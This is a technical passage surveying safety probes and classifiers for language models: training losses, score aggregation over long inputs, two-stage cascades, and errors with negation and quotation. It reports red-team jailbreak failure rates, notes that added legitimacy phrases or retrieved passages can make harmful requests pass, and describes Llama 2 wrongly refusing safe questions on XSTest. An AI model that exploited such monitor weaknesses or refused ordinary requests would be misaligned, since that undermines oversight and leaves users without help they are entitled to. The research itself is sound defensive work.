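$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{n} w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{n} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the whole exchange and $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. The softmax weighting now applies to the penalties instead of the scores, so the probe still produces a separate score at every token.

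The earlier exchanges A and B share a harmless opening, after which A turns harmful. Suppose the opening has 100 windows that all score −4, followed by 40 windows at +4 in A and 40 at −4 in B. In A, each window at +4 gets $e^8$, or about 3,000, times the weight of a window at −4, so the whole opening gets less than 0.1% of the weight. In B, all windows have the same weight, so the opening gets 71%. Training therefore adjusts the opening's scores almost entirely based on B, whose harmless label is correct for the opening.

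The same weights penalize false alarms heavily. If a harmless exchange has 999 windows at −4 and one at +4, the high window gets 75% of the weight. This suits a streaming scorer, since a single flag is enough to stop an answer.

To test the design, Cunningham and colleagues trained versions of the probe without the smoothing, without the weights, and without either. They kept the thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate and ran each version on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. The version with neither smoothing nor weights let the most harmful answers through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, with about 1.4% of harmful answers getting past the final probe. Performance peaked at a window of about 16 tokens.

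They also tried training on the highest score so far, $\max_{s\le t}\sigma(\bar z_s)$, where $\sigma$ converts a logit to a probability. This matches streaming use, where a flag can't be withdrawn once raised. The resulting probe did worse, as did a version that introduced the maximum gradually during training. Training on the maximum corrects only the single highest window, which makes learning harder.

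At the start of training, the probe's scores are arbitrary, but softmax weighting still gives extra weight to any window that happens to score high, and the error can reinforce itself. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a fix that makes each weight proportional to $e^{\beta p_t/T}$, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability of harm, $T$ is a fixed temperature, and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the standard deviation of the predictions. Early in training, the predictions barely differ, so $\beta$ is near zero and all tokens get about the same weight.

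Ant Group compared training penalties. Average F1 on whole responses was 0.854 with equal weights, 0.865 with its reproduction of the loss from Cunningham and colleagues, and 0.873 with the adaptive weights. The last two tied on average token-level AUROC, so the adaptive weights add little beyond the Cunningham loss.

### Very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on very long prompts made of code repositories. Some prompts contained a request for help with a cyberattack at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, and others contained only harmless coding requests.

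One of their rules, MultiMax, uses several sets of learned weights, called heads. Each head scores every token, and the rule adds up the heads' maximums:

$$\sum_{h}\max_t z_{h,t}$$

Their preferred probe instead takes the maximum of rolling means over windows of ten tokens, with attention weights inside each window.

| Rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
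| Attention weighting | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average, γ = 0.5 | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging and attention weighting failed as the million-token calculation predicts. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention weighting flags too much on long inputs, but in their results it flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most attacks. Taking a maximum restored detection, but some versions produced many more false alarms.

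The false alarms are also unsurprising, because the maximum of a million noisy scores tends to be higher than the maximum of a thousand. If scores were independent and followed a normal curve, the maximum would typically lie 4.9 standard deviations above the mean for a million scores and 3.2 for a thousand. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts, so the scores of long harmless prompts could exceed them. Adding up 20 maximums probably made the problem worse. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes many of the highest spikes, which would explain why the rolling means did so much better.

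However, attention weighting can work on long inputs. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long prompts, it missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. The maximum of rolling means performs similarly without resource-intensive training on long prompts. Its overall error rate was about the same as for two other designs, one of which replaced the rolling means with MultiMax when scoring new prompts. The researchers chose the rolling-means design partly because its results varied less between training runs than the MultiMax version's.

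### Harmless texts full of alarming words

He and colleagues come to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that softmax weights and hard maximums both let a few high-scoring tokens decide the verdict, so probes learn to spot dangerous words instead of dangerous intent. Their own probe trains on the mean of the eight highest windows, each 16 tokens long. For harmless exchanges only, they add a penalty when window scores vary a lot:

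$$\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_t p_t \bar z_t}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t=\sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

The weights $p_t$ make high-scoring windows count more, so a burst of high scores in an otherwise low-scoring text incurs a large penalty. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made the probe slightly worse. He and colleagues explain that a harmful exchange may have several separate harmful parts, such as a request and a later elaboration, and the penalty weakens those signals too.

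They report a true-positive rate 35.55% higher than that of a strong streaming baseline when both wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges. The wording suggests a relative gain, which could mean a rise from 60% to 81%. But the 16.80% gain they report on another measure is in percentage points, so the 35.55% may be too. Either way the improvement is large, and it is easy to miss in the ordinary AUROC, which rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%.

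The other measure is *log-space AUROC*, which covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lowest rates. Guessing scores about 2%. On biology tests with a Llama model, the probe from Cunningham and colleagues scored 65.4%. Training on the eight highest windows raised this to 78.8%, and the variance penalty raised it to 82.2%. The gain on chemistry tests was much smaller, from 78.9% to 81.7%, and is less certain because repeated runs of the new method varied by two or three points.

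The method helped even less on a general collection of "high-stakes" conversations, including medical notes and mental health discussions. It beat the earlier probe by about one point or less and trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. He and colleagues suggest this may be because the conversations averaged 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons data, and because the labels followed a loose definition that no expert had checked.

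A third reason seems at least as likely. Whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on the whole conversation, and the evidence may be in every sentence. A plain mean suits this question, and on doctor–patient dialogues the mean probe scored 98.4% with the Llama model, compared with 91.1% for the new method. Ant Group's probe similarly takes the maximum to detect whether a response contains anything unsafe, but averages over the response to classify what the user wanted.

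### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kramár and colleagues found that taking the maximum token score preserves detection on long inputs, but He and colleagues found that maximum-like rules respond to keywords. The harmless texts used in each study explain much of this disagreement.

He et al. tested a version of the maximum of rolling means on two sets of biology data. In the first, the harmless texts were everyday chats with a chatbot, and the rule scored 93.4% in log-space AUROC with the Llama model, close to the 96.0% of their own method. In the second, both harmful and harmless texts were conversations about biology, and the rule scored 19.6%, compared with 68.3% for their method. The maximum works well only when dangerous vocabulary appears mostly in dangerous texts.

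The long harmless prompts at Google DeepMind were coding requests, which are more like ordinary chats than discussions of how an attack works. Kramár and colleagues also tested much shorter harmless conversations about security, and some maximum-like rules did very badly on them. The moving average with $\gamma = 0.5$ flagged 75% and one version of MultiMax flagged 70%, while the plain mean flagged 8% and the preferred probe flagged 11%. These figures are rough, because the test probably had only 61 conversations (every percentage is a multiple of 1/61), but they support He and colleagues' complaint about keywords.

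The two preferred probes also combine token scores in much the same way. He et al. use the eight highest windows only in training. In live use, they smooth the scores with a moving average ($\gamma = 0.1$), and in their analysis of individual exchanges, they count a harmful exchange as caught if its highest smoothed score crosses the threshold. This rule takes the maximum of local averages, as does the one Kramár et al. chose. The two probes differ mainly in how their token scores were trained.

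Neither study tested harmless security or virology inputs that were hundreds of thousands of tokens long. False alarms are likely to be most common on these inputs, because their length creates many chances for one and their vocabulary raises every score.

### Overlapping windows are not separate evidence

He and colleagues attribute their gain to requiring several windows to support a harmful verdict, so that one alarming word is not enough. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because the windows overlap. With windows of 16 tokens that advance one token at a time, every token appears in 16 windows. A single spike raises the scores of all 16 by the same amount, so the mean of the eight highest scores equals the highest score. The protection against isolated spikes therefore comes from averaging within each window, which the earlier probe already did.

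Longer spikes make little difference. Seven windows contain all ten tokens of the chemical name in the table, and each scores

$$\frac{10\times 8 + 6\times(-4)}{16} = 3.5$$

The next highest window contains nine of the ten tokens and scores 2.75. The mean of the eight is 3.4, only 0.1 below the maximum. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, which may be one sentence.

Windows that don't overlap would provide more independent evidence. The name would then raise the score of only one of the eight windows, and the text would score −3.1. But a passage of 40 harmful tokens fills only two and a half such windows, so the text containing it would score −1.5 and pass. A rule that requires evidence from many places will miss harm that occurs in only one, as the mean does.

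The measured gains are real even if this explanation is doubtful. Since the rule is not applied in live use, the gains must come from how training changed the token scores. To keep the training loss low, a probe has to give low scores to even the eight most suspicious windows of a harmless text, and the variance penalty pushes down any scores that stand out. Across many harmless texts with alarming words, this should teach the probe to score those words lower in harmless contexts. Window-level scores did vary less after training with the penalty.

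He and colleagues also tested whether probes wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. They combined 64 words related to biological weapons with harmless settings such as crossword clues and translation requests, and kept 448 prompts that a language model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe and a separate classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main tests. The new method beat the earlier probe by 1.5 and 2.7 points of AUROC on two language models. Most probes still wrongly flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a video game about spreading a disease.

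Another approach is to give the probe a memory of earlier tokens. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compares a probe that judges each token by itself with two that have memory. One keeps moving averages of the language model's activations at several speeds, and the other uses a small recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every token. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, average F1 on responses written by or paired with various models was 0.815 without memory, 0.858 with moving averages and 0.845 with the recurrent network. But on prompts about cyberattacks and weapons, the order was reversed with a newer Qwen model. The probe without memory scored 0.833, and the other two scored below 0.8.

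Memory also made flags last longer. About 93% of the texts flagged by the moving-average probes had at least 50 consecutive tokens above 0.5, compared with 60–69% for the probes without memory. This is weaker evidence than the F1 scores, because a moving average stays high for a while after the alarming text ends. The long runs partly result from the averaging and don't show that the flags are correct.

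### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

An operator doesn't have to settle every case with the token scores. In a *two-stage system*, or cascade, a cheap scorer checks everything and passes some cases to a larger model. If the cheap scorer costs $c_1$ per answer, the larger model costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of answers goes to the second stage, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Cunningham and colleagues initially used a small language model as the first stage. It needed about a third as much compute as the second-stage model and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the second-stage model's compute as 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. They then replaced the small model with a probe, which needs almost no compute and passed on 5.5%. The average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the saving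 they report. Most of the saving comes from the reduced compute in the first stage, because the average would have fallen only to 0.39 if the small model had passed on 5.5%.

In this system the probe cannot block an answer by itself. When it passes an answer on, the system combines both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives +3 and the classifier gives −5, the combined score is −0.6, and with a threshold at zero the system sends the answer to the user. On a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, so about 109 of every 110 cases that reached the second stage ended without a refusal. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying many users.

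Combining the logits also worked better than using either scorer alone. The probe's and the classifier's rankings of exchanges differed more than those of two text classifiers of different sizes. Their mistakes probably differ because only the probe reads activations, and averaging helps most when the scorers make different mistakes.

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, the probe releases prompts that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one, and passes the rest to a Gemini judge. The results were best when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts. Passing on more made them worse, because the judge then replaced some of the probe's correct verdicts with wrong ones. Another setting had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean passing on roughly 2% of prompts if they all cost the same to check.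 The error bars are wide, so these percentages are only a rough guide for other systems.

A second stage can correct false alarms, but it can't catch a harmful answer that the first stage released. If the first stage sends 95% of harmful answers to the second, which confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and even a perfect second stage would catch only 95%. *PGuard* reports that, in a test with prompts designed to produce unsafe responses, adding a larger reviewing model raised the average score from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely by reducing false alarms. Of some 28,600 ordinary responses, the first-stage probe sent about 61 (0.215%) for review, and 16 remained blocked afterward. To catch more harmful answers, an operator has to lower the probe's threshold, which sends more responses for review.

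## Negation, quotation and intent: how much context the scorer needs

If a score is wrong because the scorer wasn't given the word "not", no rule for combining scores can correct it. In the cleaning example, the words that made the sentence about chloramine gas a warning were in an adjacent sentence. Sometimes the necessary context is further away, and for some questions it isn't written anywhere.

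### Where the deciding words are

Each row of this table shows a *minimal pair*, two nearly identical texts that contain the same alarming words. The last column gives the shortest stretch of text a reader needs to tell them apart.

| What decides | Harmless | Harmful | Smallest sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of "never" | "Never mix bleach with ammonia." | "Never hesitate to mix bleach with ammonia." | the sentence |
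| Reported speech | "The claim that drinking bleach cures flu has put people in hospital." | "Drinking bleach cures flu." | the sentence |
| Refusal | "I won't explain how to poison a neighbour's dog." | "I'll explain how to poison a neighbour's dog." | the sentence |
| Warning | "Never mix bleach with ammonia. Together they release toxic gas." | "To get back at your flatmate, mix bleach with ammonia. Together they release toxic gas." | the sentence before |
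| Pronoun | "The grapes are in the fridge. Give him twenty of them." | "The sleeping pills are in the drawer. Give him twenty of them." | the sentence that names the thing |
| Fiction | "I'll read the killer's part. I put the powder in his tea." | "I have to tell someone. I put the powder in his tea." | the sentence that sets the scene, often in an earlier message |
| Purpose | "I'm breastfeeding. How long does this drug stay in the blood?" | "The coroner mustn't find it. How long does this drug stay in the blood?" | wherever the user gives the reason |

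Both sentences in the first row contain "never", so a scorer that only looks for a negative word near "bleach" will get one of them wrong. The scorer has to identify the words "never" applies to, which are called its *scope*. Scope can be subtle even in a short sentence. "Don't mix bleach with ammonia indoors" seems to allow mixing them outdoors.

Fiction is less of an excuse than the table suggests. The scene-setting sentence shows that the speaker isn't confessing, but someone could still use a working poison recipe recited by a character in a play. An evaluator has to decide whether to score sincerity or usefulness to a poisoner, because the context that settles whether the speaker is sincere may be irrelevant to whether the recipe is useful.

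The words that determine how a sentence should be scored can also come after it, as in "Heat the mixture until it smokes. That was the leaflet's advice, and it was wrong." A streaming scorer that waits for each full stop can catch a late "not" within a sentence, but it will still get this example wrong because it scores the instruction before reading the next sentence.

### Purposes that nobody states

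Suppose someone's entire conversation with a chatbot is the question "How can I open a pin lock without the key?" The person may be locked out, curious or trying to break into someone else's flat, and reading more of the conversation won't show which, because there is no more to read. If a burglar and a homeowner send identical text, a scorer that reads only text must give both the same score, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

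The scorer can at best estimate what share of the people asking the question mean harm. If one in 1,000 is a burglar, the ideal score is 0.001 for everyone, including the burglar. Blocking the question then makes sense only if helping one burglar is worse than refusing 999 other people. The operator has to make that judgement, even with a better classifier. Asking users for a reason may not reveal their intent, since burglars can also say that they lost their keys.

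An annotator who must label this question harmful or harmless has to guess its purpose, and a scorer that gives a different label will look wrong. It would be better to let annotators mark the purpose as unstated, or to score how much the answer would help a burglar, which can at least be judged from the text.

A related mistake is to label a text with more context than the scorer gets. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small safety classifier that reads one prompt at a time. Some of its apparent misses were prompts that were harmless alone and harmful only in a conversation it could not see. The purpose in such cases was available to someone, just not to the scorer. (Intent spread over several turns raises further problems, which belong with the scoring of conversations.)

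### A larger unit or a wider context

An evaluator can give a scorer the missing words either by enlarging the scored unit, for example from sentences to paragraphs, or by keeping the sentence as the unit and letting the scorer read the text around it.

The second option is enough for most rows of the table. The scorer still judges only "Together they release toxic gas" and uses the sentence before it as context. Scoring a sentence rather than a paragraph also shows a reviewer which sentence is the problem.

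A larger unit is necessary when the property being judged belongs to a larger stretch of text. For example, judging whether an answer refuses a request requires reading all of it, because an answer can refuse in its first sentence and comply in its fourth.

Even a single token can be a workable unit if the context is wide enough. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced how two open models process phrases such as "not an amphibian". Early in the computation, the models copy information about "not" to the position of the word it negates, so the activation at "amphibian" depends on whether "not" came before it. A probe that scores "ammonia" in "never mix bleach with ammonia" could in principle use the same kind of information, although they did not test safety probes.

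Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared narrow and wide context by testing two systems. The older one used one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers alone. The newer one used a single classifier to read each answer together with its prompt. Some answers look harmless without the question, so the newer system should miss fewer harmful ones. Testers tried to get past each system and obtain detailed help with weapons of mass destruction. A failure counted as serious if one approach worked on more than five of the eight target questions.

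The older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries (1.9 per 100,000), and the newer one had 2 in 226,000 (0.9 per 100,000). The rate roughly halved, but the counts are so small that the difference could be chance. If both systems were equally good and each query were independent, the newer system would have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. A later two-stage system, which also read answers with their prompts, had 5 serious failures in 569,000 queries. This is nearly the same rate as the newer system's, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

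The two systems also differed in ways other than context. The older answer-only classifier was a smaller model than its replacement, and it guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the newer one guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in guarded models matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The difference in classifier size is harder to rule out as a cause. The result is consistent with the idea that a classifier needs the prompt to judge an answer, but it can't show how much of the gain came from reading the prompt.

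### Scorers that see the negation and ignore it

A scorer with all the necessary text can still get the meaning wrong. The clearest early evidence is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of 3,728 short test sentences in 29 groups. The harmless sentences copy the wording of hateful ones as closely as possible. The sentences average about nine words, and every scorer received the whole text. The table gives the accuracy of four hate speech detectors of the time: two BERT models (small language models) trained on different datasets, and two commercial products.

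| Type of case | Correct label | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hate ("I hate immigrants") | hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Negated praise ("Immigrant lives do not matter") | hateful | 85.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Negated hate ("No immigrant deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | harmless | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
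| Hate aimed at "they", with the group named in another sentence | hateful | 85.7% | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Praise ("I love immigrants") | harmless | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% |

Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, got only 5 of the 133 negated cases right. SiftNinja did very well on them because it flagged hardly anything, harmless or hateful, and it missed 92% of plain hate.

The other high scores deserve the same suspicion, because accuracy on one half of a minimal pair means little without accuracy on the other half. Perspective caught every case in which the target was a pronoun, but it also flagged 46% of sentences such as "I love immigrants". It may therefore have reacted to the mention of a group next to strong language, rather than working out who "they" are.

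HateCheck is also easier than real moderation in one respect, because its sentences, including those the detectors got wrong, are ones that people found easy. Röttger and colleagues left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and removed cases on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label.

Later models did better but had similar trouble with quotation. Philosophers distinguish *using* words from *mentioning* them. Someone who repeats a slogan to object to it is mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested whether models could make this distinction in replies to hate speech and misinformation (*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, 2024). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, mistook the quoted words for the writer's own in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation.

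When asked to judge the replies themselves, as a moderator would, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% as hateful and 10% as misleading. It made this mistake on 16% of the replies where it had confused use with mention and on 5% of the rest. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors, which suggests that some of them came from the instructions rather than the model's ability. A scorer can make the same mistake when a chain of thought raises a bad option in order to reject it.

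Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model can process "not" and still answer as if the word were absent. They gave six small open models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the logits of two possible next words, one correct with "not" and the other correct without it. The models gave the correct word the higher logit 92–97% of the time on sentences without "not", but only 45–58% of the time on the negated ones, which is about chance.

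Yet adding "not" moved the models' preference in the right direction in 95–98% of cases, though not far enough. Suppose a model favours "frog" over "dog" by 5 logits in the plain sentence and by 2 in the negated one. The negation has reduced the gap, but the model will still output "frog". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to parts of the later layers that promote words often found together. When they prevented those layers from drawing on most of the earlier text, accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%.

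Larger models still have this problem. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation and asked again. A model fails if it answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, including 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

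These rates probably overstate the risk for ordinary scoring, because the models were answering strange questions rather than judging text. A person asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might also assume a typing error. The link with confidence is still worrying, because it suggests that a judge may be most likely to miss a negation when the sentence without it is very familiar.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, studied a task closer to judging. They asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals about moral dilemmas, worded as either "They should" or "They should not". A consistent judge that agrees with one wording should disagree with the other. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. By this measure, support among four small open models rose from 24% to 77% when "not" was added.

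In those figures, support of 24% means the models agreed with "should" 24% of the time, and support of 77% under the negated wording means they agreed with "should not" 23% of the time. On average, "not" made almost no difference to how often they said yes. Disagreeing with both statements isn't always a contradiction, because an action can be allowed without being required, but human coders found only one answer in 198 that took this position. They also found that the yes-or-no measure overstated real support by 38%, so the true swing is smaller. Commercial models were mostly less sensitive to wording, and a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57% less sensitive than the version that doesn't.

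An LLM judge could not replace the human coders because it recorded refusals to take a side as yes or no. Anyone using a judge can easily check for this fault, and for sensitivity to the question's wording, by asking whether each answer in a sample is harmful, asking separately whether it is harmless, and allowing "can't tell" as a reply. If the judge says yes to both questions or no to both, the wording decided the verdict.

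### Embeddings and negation

Some evaluators avoid judges and measure how similar an answer is to a reference answer. They convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and compare the two lists, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Negation is a serious problem for this method because "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share their topic and nearly all their words.

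*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". One popular embedding model gave a paraphrase of this sentence a similarity score of 0.82 and its negation 0.94. None of the nine models in this example scored the paraphrase higher. This example is worse than most. Across the pairs that people had rated closest in meaning, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher about half the time. A correct answer in loosely similar words may therefore score no better than a wrong answer that copies the reference and adds "not".

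Reading two texts together works better than embedding them separately. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested search models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair has two queries, one for each document, and a model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ranking passes ½ × ½, or 25%, of the pairs. A model that ignores the negation does worse than random, because it tends to rank the same document first for both queries and so gets exactly one right.

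Models that embed the query and the document separately passed 6.5–39% of the pairs. Among models that read both at once, the best specialised ranker passed 65% and the best general language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, passed 77%. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the ranker that reached 65% has only 278 million parameters, while several 7-billion-parameter models that embed the texts separately stayed below 20%. Reading both texts at once doesn't guarantee a high score either, as one 7-billion-parameter model that did so passed only 32%.

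Extra training on these pairs helped every type of model, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to a second test of queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips. A scorer can apparently learn one form of negation without learning another.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how search methods score documents before and after they are edited to support the opposite of the original claim. On the smallest edits, a word-counting formula called BM25 scored the original higher 84% of the time, compared with 58% and 56% for two recent embedding models. The edits probably removed words that also appeared in the search query, which lowered the BM25 score. The result doesn't show that BM25 understands negation, since a similar word-counting method passed only 2% of the pairs in the test by van den Elsen and colleagues.

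### Harmless questions with alarming words

Scorers also make the opposite mistake of finding harmful intent where there is none. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to buy a can of coke. It also includes 200 unsafe questions made by changing a few words, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

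XSTest originally tested whether chatbots refuse a question, rather than whether a scorer flags it. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 16%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

Llama 2 did worst on questions that name a safe setting, fully refusing 24 of 25 and partly refusing the other. Asked how to kill someone in *Call of Duty*, it declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life". The refusal mentions the video game, so the model had evidently processed the context. Röttger and colleagues call this kind of error *lexical overfitting*, an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Keyword-driven spikes in token scores look like the same fault on a smaller scale.

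Newer classifiers do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% for its model, Arbiter, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for LR-Guard. XSTest has 250 safe questions, so these rates amount to 12 and 10 false alarms, a difference too small to rank the two models.

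A good XSTest result is also weak evidence that a scorer handles negation. One of the test's questions is how not to bomb a test at school. A scorer can pass by interpreting "bomb" as "fail", and the question would be just as harmless without "not". The benchmark is also old enough to have been used in training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists some 21,000 records from XSTest among the source material for its own classifier, evidently variations on the 450 originals. Classifiers trained on such data will do better on XSTest than on new questions of the same kind.

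### Training on pairs that differ in intent

If "chlorine" appears mostly in harmful training texts, a classifier will learn to treat the word as a sign of harm. Developers can correct this with minimal pairs. For every harmful text, they add a harmless one with the same topic and vocabulary, so the word no longer predicts the label.

The evidence that a classifier could draw from one word alone is

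$$\log\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose "chlorine" occurs in 90 of 100 harmful texts and 1 of 100 harmless ones. The word is then evidence of harm with a weight of log 90, or about 4.5, which is strong enough to decide most cases. Now add a harmless partner for each harmful text, and suppose 90 of these partners mention chlorine. The word now occurs in 91 of 200 harmless texts, so its weight drops to about 0.7. The classifier has to separate the two classes by something else, ideally what the writer wants to do with the chlorine.

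Astroware AI applied this idea systematically in HaloGuard, its classifier for user prompts. It divided harmful requests into 2,416 narrow types and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with a legitimate purpose such as history, law or forensic work. The counterpart of arson, for example, is fire investigation, which also uses the terms "accelerant" and "ignition point". A language model then wrote each harmful prompt and its harmless partner together, so that both had the same style. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts, averaged over seven benchmarks, and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The report doesn't compare it with the same model trained without pairs, so how much the pairs contributed to these results is unknown.

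Pairs can also teach the classifier a new shortcut. If the harmless half always mentions a statute or a research purpose, the classifier may learn that such phrases make a request safe, and anyone can add them to a harmful request. HaloGuard's developers partly guard against this by adding the same disguises, such as claims of authority and educational excuses, to both halves of a pair.

The probe in the *SingProbe Technical Report* could also, in theory, learn to distinguish writing styles instead of intentions, because a model without safety restrictions wrote the harmful prompts and an ordinary safety-trained model wrote their harmless counterparts.

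### What extra context costs

A scorer that sees the question as well as the answer may penalise the answer for harmful content in the question. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the model replies, "I can't help with that, but the council can mediate if the barking keeps you awake." The answer alone is harmless, but a scorer that sees both may block the refusal because the question mentions poison.

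Training data can encourage a scorer to judge answers by the question alone. If 90% of the harmful questions in a dataset have harmful answers, a scorer can be right about 90% of those answers without reading them. Ant Group's team therefore gave questions and answers separate labels and paired each harmful question with both harmful answers and refusals. If half of the answers are refusals, guessing from the question alone is right only half the time. Evaluators can test for this fault by separately measuring the false-positive rate on refusals of harmful questions, which are too rare in ordinary chats to have much effect on an overall average.

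Extra text can also make a scorer too lenient. She, Peterson and colleagues (*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, 2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to the input of five safety classifiers, as happens when a chatbot looks things up before answering. The passages should not have changed any verdict, but they changed 11% of verdicts on prompts and 8% of verdicts on answers. All the prompts were harmful, and 72% of the changed verdicts on prompts went from a correct "unsafe" to a wrong "safe". The team also checked 150 of the changed verdicts on answers by hand and found that 64% had changed for the worse.

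Adding one passage impaired the classifiers almost as much as adding ten. For four of the five classifiers, passages related to the question changed more verdicts on answers than random ones did, perhaps because related passages are harder to ignore. Neither more reasoning nor a prompt adapted to the added passages helped much. So more context isn't always better. The user's question and the rest of the answer will usually contain the words needed to judge a sentence in that answer, and adding retrieved documents may only make the scorer less accurate.

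## Scoring whole answers, paragraphs, sentences and claims

Some faults don't belong to any one sentence. Every sentence in an answer about a painkiller can be true, and the answer can still fail to mention that the drug is dangerous with alcohol. The last paragraph can contradict the first, or the answer can clearly explain something the user didn't ask about. A judge who gives the whole answer one score can take all of these faults into account, whereas someone scoring each sentence has nowhere to record an omission.

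A single score for a whole answer can't show what went wrong. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that explained T cells, a kind of immune cell, to a young child and got a middling score for age appropriateness. The words were simple, but the explanation described the cells shooting tiny guns. An explanation with no guns but much longer words might get the same score, though its developer would have to fix a different problem. A written justification helps, but the developer still has to match it to the text for each of hundreds of answers.

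### Judges miss more errors in longer texts

LLM judges also become less thorough as texts get longer. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, gave three judges (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) the same translations in pieces of different sizes. Counting both source and translation, segments of one or a few sentences averaged 103 tokens, whole documents 507, and random groups of five documents 2,713. The judges had to list every translation error with its type and severity, so a thorough judge would have found the same errors at every size.

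The language model judges in Domhan and Zhu's study found considerably fewer errors in longer pieces of text. Haiku and GPT-4o also got worse at ranking translation systems, measured by the share of system pairs they put in the same order as human annotators. Sonnet's list of errors averaged about 300 tokens when it read a whole document at once, while its combined lists came to about 1,000 when it read the same document segment by segment. Domhan and Zhu note that 99% of ordinary chat replies are shorter than 516 tokens, so the models may have learned to stop writing before a long list is complete.

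Showing the judge the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time worked much better than some more obvious remedies. The number of errors it listed then stayed fairly steady at all three sizes, and on long texts those errors matched the human annotations better. The same combination of a small unit and a wide context also suits negation. Of the obvious remedies, giving the judge five worked examples of about the right length added only a few errors to its lists, and its rankings still got worse on longer texts. Asking for an overall quality score as well as the errors didn't help either.

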